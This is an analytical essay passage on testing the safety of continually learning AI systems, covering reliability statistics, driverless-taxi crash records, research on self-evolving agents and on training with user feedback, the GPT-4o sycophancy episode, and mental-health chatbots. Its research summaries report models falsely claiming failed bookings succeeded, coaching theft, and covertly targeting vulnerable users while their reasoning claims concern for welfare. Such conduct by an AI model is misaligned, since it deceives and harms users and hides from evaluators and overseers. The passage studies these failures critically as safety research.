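The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and a companion can easily break this assumption. If its stored notes have led it to discourage a man from going out today, it will probably do the same tomorrow. Suppose the three million conversations come from 30,000 people, and each person's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless. The test then contains only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this kind of dependence by assigning a separate probability to a failure that immediately follows another.

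Testers must also recognise harm when they see it. If they notice only one harmful conversation in ten, the bound is 30/*n* rather than 3/*n*. They would entirely miss harm that no single conversation reveals, as could happen if a man gradually lost touch with his friends over a year.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

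In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which amounts to about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

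One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because testing tends to find the common bugs first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures.

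Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program shared far more failures than they would have if the failures were independent. Testing whether shared failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

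Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record allows someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they show that a system which has run for a time *t*₀ without failure will survive a further time *t* with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has caused no harm so far therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again without causing any. After three million harmless conversations, for example, there is a 50% chance that the next three million will also be harmless. At 100 million conversations a week, those take only about five hours, and the chance of a whole week without harm is about 3%. An observer with good reasons to expect a low rate of harm can be more confident, but most of that confidence will come from those reasons, not from the test.

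Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at this work after 20 years and stood by its basic message. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, and fast computers have moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether each result is judged correctly. An insulin controller suits simulation well because a computer can simulate a night very quickly, but a simulated user will lie on his sensor only if a programmer thought to include that. Developers can have one chatbot play the user of another, but they would still need evidence that the simulated user reacts as a lonely man would.

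### A probability for "never"

Clean tests can show only that failures are rare, and a rare failure is still likely to happen eventually. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, instead estimate the probability that a system is "perfect", meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. A program either is perfect or isn't, but assessors can judge how likely it is to be perfect from its simplicity, any proofs about it and its test results.

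A high probability of perfection differs from a low failure rate. A program that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly fail at some point in 100 million uses, but a program with a 99% probability of perfection has at least a 99% chance of getting through any number of uses without a failure.

The idea came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this system was perfect, so the requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software. With two complex systems, assessors cannot just multiply the failure rates, because both systems may fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby show that assessors can multiply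 the failure rate of one system by the probability that the other is imperfect.

Their argument assumes the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails every time the primary system fails. Both systems then fail only if the primary fails and the backup is imperfect. Imperfection is a property of the backup as a whole, so a failure of the primary on some particular demand does not make it any more likely. If *p*_A is the primary's probability of failing on a demand and *p*_B is the probability that the backup is imperfect, then

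P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If *p*_A is one in a thousand and *p*_B is one in a hundred, the bound is one in 100,000. In practice, assessors do not know either number exactly, and a mistake in the safety requirements could undermine both systems at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for such shared causes and suggest a cautious value of one in 100,000, which doubles the total in this example.

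An insulin pump could use the same arrangement, with a self-tuning controller and a simple, fixed run-time monitor that checks each dose against a limit. The user gets an overdose only if the controller proposes one and the monitor fails to block it. Learning may change *p*_A but not *p*_B, so even if the controller came to propose an overdose every time, the product could not exceed *p*_B. The term for shared causes would still matter, because a faulty sensor gives both components wrong readings.

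Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine the probability that software has no dangerous faults with a record of operation without failures. If the software does have dangerous faults, nobody knows how often they cause failures, so the paper uses the failure rate that gives the worst forecast. This rate is low enough for the faults to have stayed hidden so far but high enough for them to show up later. Assuming constant failures would be less cautious, because a few days without failure would then practically rule faults out.

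Suppose the probability *P* that the software has no faults is 50%, and a fleet of cars has used it for a year without a failure. The probability of another year without failure is at least 83%. For ten more years it is at least 60%, and it never falls below 50% over any period. But a single failure reduces *P* to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers do abandon their earlier argument and look for the fault.

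Any value for *P* is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that there is little public evidence on how often particular development methods produce software without faults. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead uses the operating records of earlier, similar systems. A high value may be reasonable for a few lines of code that compare a dose with a limit. For a companion that talks to millions of people about anything they like, any defensible value would be close to zero, since one of its replies will eventually hurt somebody.

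### When the system changes during the test

All these calculations assume that every test is of the same system. Butler and Finelli note that the problem gets harder if *p* changes over time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a driverless car's test miles to support a claim about reliability only if the same version of the software drove them. Under that rule, a companion's count of harm-free conversations returns to zero whenever its developer retrains it, and an insulin controller that updates itself after every reading may never build up a count.

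Testers can sometimes get round this by counting a user's first year as one trial, because all the controllers leave the factory in the same state and learn by the same procedure. If 3,000 users get through their first year without serious harm, the rule of three bounds the risk for a new user's first year at one in a thousand. This works only if each controller learns from its own user alone, because controllers that pool their data could all go wrong together. It also gives no bound for the second year, by which time each controller has learnt more.

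Otherwise, someone has to assume something about how the old version relates to the new one. A history of safe updates offers a little support for such an assumption. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe updates, this is 92%, assuming the eleventh update is the same kind of change as the first ten.

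Conservative Bayesian inference makes such assumptions explicit. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Few assessors can defend a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the conservative method requires only partial statements from them, such as "I am 80% sure that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case failure rate is an example.

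*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. It assigns 90% confidence to the additional assumption that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. If the assessor ignores the winter record, 200 summer scenarios without a failure justify 84.4% confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in a thousand. Including 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the starting assumptions limit the confidence it can give.

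The software stays the same in this example. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers a vehicle that has itself changed, presumably for the better. "No worse than before" is harder to justify there. An assessor can look up how often it rains in summer, but she has no such statistics on what a companion picked up from a month of conversations. An update may also help most users but make the companion more dangerous for a few, even if it is no worse on average. She cannot use the method to check whether 90% is the right figure, but a regulator can at least see the figure and object to it.

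Poor records weaken the old evidence further. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a car's safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They show that assessors who rely on such a log can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to use it cautiously. An insulin controller's log would have the same defect if it counted wrong doses without recording whether they were too large or too small.

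### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have one of the largest public records of any system that developers train and then keep changing. Waymo (2026), which runs them in several American cities, counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its total with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human figures are averages for surface streets, so they include drunk and tired drivers.

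Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the taxis are safer than the average driver on these roads, but it also disproves the claim that they never harm anyone.

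The analysis is Waymo's own, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also mentions two limitations that analysts have raised, that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The second matters because, even if there had been no fatal crash in 270 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the fatal crash rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the death rate for American driving as a whole.

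The total also combines many versions of the software. Successive reports in 2026 put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 92%, then 94% and then 95%, but these rises are too small to show whether updates are making the cars safer. Waymo's 94% represented 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers and three for the taxis. One more taxi crash would have lowered the figure to 92%.

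In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) looked at when human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's earlier road tests, to find a trend across software updates. They concluded that models of such trends could help with planning tests. A trend is not enough to show that a particular version is safe, though, because an update can make the software worse even if most updates improve it.

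To assess one version by itself, testers would need to keep the software unchanged for millions of miles. The benchmark of 50 serious-injury crashes in about 220 million miles is one per 4.4 million miles. A version would have to drive about 13 million miles without such a crash before testers could conclude, using the rule of three, that it was no worse than human drivers. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, this would take a little over three weeks. Showing a 90% reduction would take about 132 million miles without such a crash, or eight months. If Waymo changes the software during those months, the claim also depends on the new version being no worse than the old one.

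## How learning after release changes what was tested

Updating a system often improves what its developers were trying to improve, but it may also unintentionally make the system more dangerous. Learning can erase safe behaviour that earlier training produced. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its own experience, or learn from users' approval, which is not the same as their welfare.

### Forgetting safe behaviour

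A system forgets when new training changes parameters that its old behaviour depended on. Suppose an insulin controller keeps a single estimate of how far one unit lowers its user's glucose, and the true figure is 35 by day and 50 at night. If it learns only from night-time data for a few weeks, its estimate will approach 50, and it will give too little insulin after lunch. Engineers can fix this by storing two estimates. Skills are much harder to separate in a neural network, because it uses the same parameters for many of them, and training on a new task does not by itself penalise the loss of an old skill.

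Goemans and colleagues warned that a continually learning model might lose its safety training in this way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such losses in self-evolving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks and use the results to improve themselves. One method they studied, Absolute Zero, has a language model set itself programming problems, try to solve them and train on the results. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps, giving them a standard test of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training continued.

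Shao and colleagues found this kind of decline even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so screening the data for dangerous content would not have prevented it. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another agent learnt to operate a computer by practising the kinds of task it had recently failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

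Most of these were small research models, and a commercial developer could repeat the safety tests before each release. But an agent that retrained itself in use would go from one version to the next without those tests.

### Memories that mislead

Stored memory can have a similar effect without changing any parameters. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that writes down lessons from its past work and reads them before new tasks. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, which refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests when it had no notes. After three rounds of work on ordinary software bugs, the agent refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the baseline agent had no notes at all, some of the change may come from simply having a lot of coding advice in the prompt. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references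 and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%.

Agents can also remember the wrong things as successes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent may save interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve those that resemble its current task. If the lonely man once praised his companion for agreeing that his friends had let him down, the companion might retrieve that conversation whenever he mentions them.

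Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. None of the seven models responded unsafely without the record, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, these figures don't measure how often an agent would pick up such a record by itself.

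In one simulation, a customer-service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Unreasonable refunds hurt the business rather than the customer, and one simulation with ten requests per test is weak evidence of how common such collapses are. But a tester who examined the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, not even a gradual decline.

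An agent may also become less safe when it reorganises its work. In another experiment, an automatic search looked for the arrangement of steps that gave the best results on coding problems. It chose a harmless-looking arrangement that produced three answers independently and then combined them. With this arrangement, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The combining step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

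Shao and colleagues also report that agents rarely notice malicious code hidden in software they download. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of such packages. This is a serious weakness, but the test did not compare the agents before and after learning, so it is not evidence that learning made them worse.

### Training on users' approval

A company has to pay annotators to judge a model's replies, but it gets approval ratings from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns if its developer repeatedly retrains it on such ratings.

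The researchers used simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, in which someone describes a problem such as gambling to a chatbot therapist, asks for help with a booking, wonders whether to do something risky, or raises a political question. The model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct in most experiments, replied, and a second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version.

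Llama had already been through safety training and, with a few exceptions, behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it learnt to do harm to get better ratings. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medication from work to sell, the model called her plan clever and told her how to do it unnoticed. In a booking task, the software always returned an error that users could not see, so the model learnt to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, the model learnt to leave out the drawbacks.

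All the simulated users in these runs rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" people, who rate harmful encouragement highly, and people who do not. The model was given notes about each user, much like those a companion keeps, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learnt to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

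Some invented ratings show why. Suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while the others rate them 2 and 8. If the probability that a particular user is gameable is *q*, encouragement earns a higher rating on average when

9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 4*q* + 8(1 − *q*), so *q* > 6/11,

or about 55%. If the model cannot tell users apart and 2% of them are gameable, honest advice earns more. Once something in the notes identifies the gameable users, the highest average rating comes from treating them differently.

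The model can also identify gameable users by a clue unrelated to their character. In one follow-up, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learnt the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, whom it mistook for gameable users.

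Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, and in the 2% experiment the notes clearly distinguished gameable users from the rest. Real clues would often be weaker. With the ratings above and 2% gameable users, a clue would have to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others before targeting the users who showed it would raise the average rating. A single message is unlikely to contain such a clue, though a year of stored notes might.

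Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training hardly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but the booking assistant then learnt the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

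Standard tests would not have caught most of this. Scores for flattery and toxicity often barely changed, and for the model trained with 2% gameable users they did not change at all. The extra safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in place. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough either, because when the researchers let it reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being.

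No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The study therefore shows that ordinary training methods can produce this failure, but not how often they do. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so the failure isn't unique to Llama. All the models tested are small by current standards, however.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

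A milder version of the problem reached the public a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

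OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

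A small change in weighting can be enough. Suppose the main signal puts an honest reply one point ahead of a flattering one, and the approval signal puts the flattering reply three points ahead. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply wins only when

1 − *w* > 3*w*,

that is, when approval counts for less than 25%. A developer who raised the weight from 20% to 30% would reverse the result. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the real weights or for how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

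OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users given the new version with that of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage. A reply that pleases people when it should not will do well on those measures as well as in training on ratings, so the test was poorly suited to showing that the training had gone wrong.

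Users of HH, the company's internal name for the version that stood out in the test, were also more likely to come back every day, according to a New York Times report that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the term for this kind of flattery. The Decoder's summary of the Times report says that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, OpenAI gave its users' ratings more weight than its experts' doubts.

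The April update was probably not the whole problem. Another reprint, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If those conversations were early cases of the same behaviour, restoring an earlier version would not have removed it completely.

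OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than a rating given seconds after a reply, but a lonely man might be satisfied with an AI companion for years while he loses touch with his friends.

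*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on successive commercial chat models, gives more specific reasons to distrust approval. The developers found that predicted user ratings agreed closely with their main measure of quality when used to compare models, but were too easy to exploit when used directly as a reward. Users often wait for the final answer before giving a rating, so a model trained on their ratings will favour a long answer over a necessary clarifying question. Users also tend to approve at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery. The developers now use these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking sample replies, so approval still has some influence on what the models learn.

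### The case against freezing

One response to these failures is to stop a system learning once it has passed its tests. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that this is not safer. According to the paper, a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, should never stop learning if it cannot learn the best possible behaviour before release but still receives a reward signal afterwards. The paper argues that a system that stops learning either becomes unsafe as conditions change or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks.

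The argument starts from the premise that conditions change, which is hard to deny. Behdin and colleagues point to seasons, worn parts, new laws, situations absent from training and the effects of the system itself, as when a recommendation feed alters its users' tastes. Suppose a frozen insulin controller has learnt that one unit lowers its user's glucose by 40. At a reading of 180, it gives two units to bring him down to 100. Then he takes up running, and each unit lowers his glucose by 60. The controller still gives two units at 180, but they now take him down to a dangerously low 60.

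Behdin and colleagues demonstrate this kind of failure with a simulated pendulum. A learner has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while rust gradually stiffens the hinge. They let one learner keep updating for 250,000 steps, saved a copy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. Without rust, the copies eventually did as well as the learner, but with rust they failed as the friction grew because they had not learnt to push hard enough.

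The next premise is that no fixed behaviour is good enough for such a world. That is true of the pendulum copies, but a companion with a memory can learn, without retraining, that its user has moved house. Behdin and colleagues accept that this may count as continual learning and say it is an open question whether a limited memory is enough. They also accept that some tasks need no further learning. Draughts is one, because researchers have solved the game completely.

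They also limit their argument to cases where people can trust the reward signal. The insulin controller comes close to meeting this condition, because its glucose readings are closely related to its user's health, even if the sensor is sometimes wrong. The companion's signal is much less trustworthy. Behdin and colleagues give click-through rates, revenue and the acceptance of suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. These measures reliably record what people did, but the simulated therapy users and the GPT-4o update show how poorly approval can reflect welfare. If the companion also changes what its user wants, as a recommendation feed can, it might earn more approval by making him more dependent.

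Even with a good signal, the system that performs best over time is not necessarily the safest, because a learner may have to try actions whose effects are still unknown. Unlike the pendulum, which can swing up again after a fall, the insulin user may not recover from an overdose. Relatedly, Behdin and colleagues recommend new performance measures because average reward can hide important differences between systems that can fail irreversibly.

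The comparison with frozen systems is also incomplete, because the usual alternative to constant learning is to freeze a version, watch how it performs and replace it with a tested new one when necessary. Behdin and colleagues accept that this periodic retraining can be a legitimate way to learn, but object that it usually depends on people to decide when and how the system changes, and so wastes feedback the system could have used earlier. But the delay also gives people a chance to review each change. Having that chance did not prevent OpenAI's mistake, although the company could correct it within days because it still had an earlier version to restore. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

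Their argument against freezing a system permanently is strong, but it is much weaker against freezing one between tests. Continued learning makes sense for the insulin controller because its user's body changes and its readings are mostly reliable. Continually updating the companion's parameters based on its user's approval would add the risks that Williams and colleagues found, without giving it a reliable way to learn what is good for him.

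### How much systems learn from live use

Few widely used language models update their parameters continually. Behdin and colleagues say that most providers train on fixed sets of data and release new models every few months, which agrees with what Goemans and colleagues report. OpenAI likewise describes making five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Ratings from live use can still affect such a model's parameters, but only when the developer trains and releases the next version. This evidence comes from researchers and developers rather than an industry survey, and practice could change quickly if someone solves the problem of forgetting.

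The main exception that Behdin and colleagues describe is Cursor Tab, which predicts programmers' next edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developer collects data on how users respond, trains a new version and releases it, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A version would receive roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time, which is a very large test by the rule of three, but the next version is ready by the time the results are in. The method led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher rate of acceptance. Even here, the parameters change in frequent releases rather than after every request, and a programmer can usually reject a bad suggestion easily.

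In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to passengers and updates itself from the results in real time. Before using it everywhere, Lyft tested it by repeatedly switching between matching policies. The company's researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They reported millions of additional rides a year, more than $30 million in extra annual revenue and shorter waits for passengers. These commercial results don't show whether the system harmed anyone.

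Even without such updates, a companion's behaviour keeps changing as its notes accumulate, so a developer who tests it only with new accounts has not tested how it will behave after a year of use.

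## Why safety on average does not protect vulnerable users

Even a system that never changes can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Suppose an insulin controller lets glucose fall to 60 mg/dL overnight. Most users will wake when the alarm sounds, drink some juice and go back to sleep. A man who lives alone and drank heavily that evening may sleep through the alarm and have a seizure. The next night, sober, he would probably wake. If his controller had stopped the insulin earlier, his glucose might never have fallen so far. His vulnerability depends on who he is, what happened that evening and how the controller behaves, so a list of his diagnoses would not reveal it.

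A chatbot's answer can also be harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user mentions a recent job loss and asks for a list of tall bridges. GPT-5, which the testers had told to act as a therapist, supplied the list. A tourist would have found it useful, but it could be fatal to someone thinking of suicide, and the only clue was the remark about the job. If 999 of every 1,000 people who ask for such a list are tourists, engineers and photographers, a chatbot that always supplies it gives a harmless answer 99.9% of the time.

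### The Therabot trial

The best evidence that a chatbot can help people with mental health problems comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. Therabot is generative, meaning it composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

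*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points in the first four weeks among people with Therabot and by 2.6 among those without it. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and worries about weight also eased more with Therabot. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), gives a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but that figure leaves out the people on the waiting list, who improved about half as much without the chatbot.

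*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service, praises the trial's design but notes that participants knew which group they were in, about 27% were already receiving treatment, and the volunteers may have been unusually young and open to AI.

Results varied widely between people. Among Therabot's users, the standard deviation of the four-week change in depression was 6.1 points, as large as the average improvement. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 16% of users stayed the same or got worse. The same calculation gives about 33% for the waiting list, so Therabot probably did not make people worse in general. But it could still have harmed a few people while helping many more, and comparing averages would not reveal that harm.

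Staff checked every reply, but only after Therabot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users mentioning suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff made only about one correction per 2,000 messages, but one for every eight people who had access. Nobody knows what would have happened without the staff, because the trial tested Therabot and its supervisors together. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said in Dartmouth's announcement that no generative AI agent was ready to work in mental health fully autonomously. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning for users in crisis.

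The trial also excluded many of the people a chatbot is most likely to harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots, reports that the trial screened out people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. This was a sensible precaution, but some users mentioned suicidal thoughts anyway, either because the screening had missed them or because they became suicidal later. Even if none of the 106 people came to serious harm, the rule of three would only show with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 3%, and that limit would not apply to the higher-risk people who were excluded.

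### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, changed after it was tested, and so did its users. Its makers wrote all the original replies in advance. They compared it with a waiting list in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). HMP Global Learning Network (2022) reports that after three and six months, concern about weight and body image had fallen more among the women who had used Tessa.

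Even this scripted version of Tessa sometimes said the wrong thing. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed its conversations with 2,409 users. When Tessa asked users to write about a time when they felt best about their body, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The script told her it was "awesome" that she could recognise such a moment, and offered to help her feel this good more often. The same reply would have been kind to someone who had written about a day at the beach.

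The researchers had included such praise to encourage people to continue. They replaced most of it with neutral wording and made some replies depend on whether the user's answer was positive or negative. From March 2020 they reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. Repairs like this last in a scripted chatbot because it cannot send a sentence that its makers have deleted.

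In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers. The following spring, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it would close its helpline, and promoted Tessa as a resource. The original researchers had built Tessa for women at risk of an eating disorder, and had referred people elsewhere if they screened positive for one. Now people who had struggled with eating disorders for years were trying it.

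According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the chatbot, Tessa, told eating disorders consultant Sharon Maxwell how much weight she could lose each week and how far to cut her calories. Maxwell said that this might sound harmless to most listeners, but that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder. Less than 24 hours after she sent NEDA her screenshots, it announced that it had taken Tessa down. Maxwell was testing Tessa, so the screenshots show that it gave dangerous advice, but not that the advice injured anyone.

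NEDA says Cass did not tell it about the change to Tessa, while Cass's founder says the contract covered the change. The people responsible also disagree about which version gave which advice. An earlier complaint, from October 2022, was that Tessa had told a user to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass's founder says this advice came from the original script, but a psychologist who helped build Tessa denies that her team wrote it. The trial is good evidence about the scripted Tessa, but it did not test the version that Maxwell used.

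### Tests with simulated patients

Researchers can't reasonably expose people in crisis to a chatbot to see what goes wrong, so they often simulate the users. Morrin and colleagues describe one such method, SIM-VAIL. It creates 30 scenarios by combining five kinds of vulnerability, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six things a user may be looking for, such as having a belief confirmed. In one scenario, a simulated user with psychosis wants the chatbot to agree with a belief, and in another, a user with depression plays down the symptoms. Each conversation has up to ten turns, and the method scores the risk at every turn.

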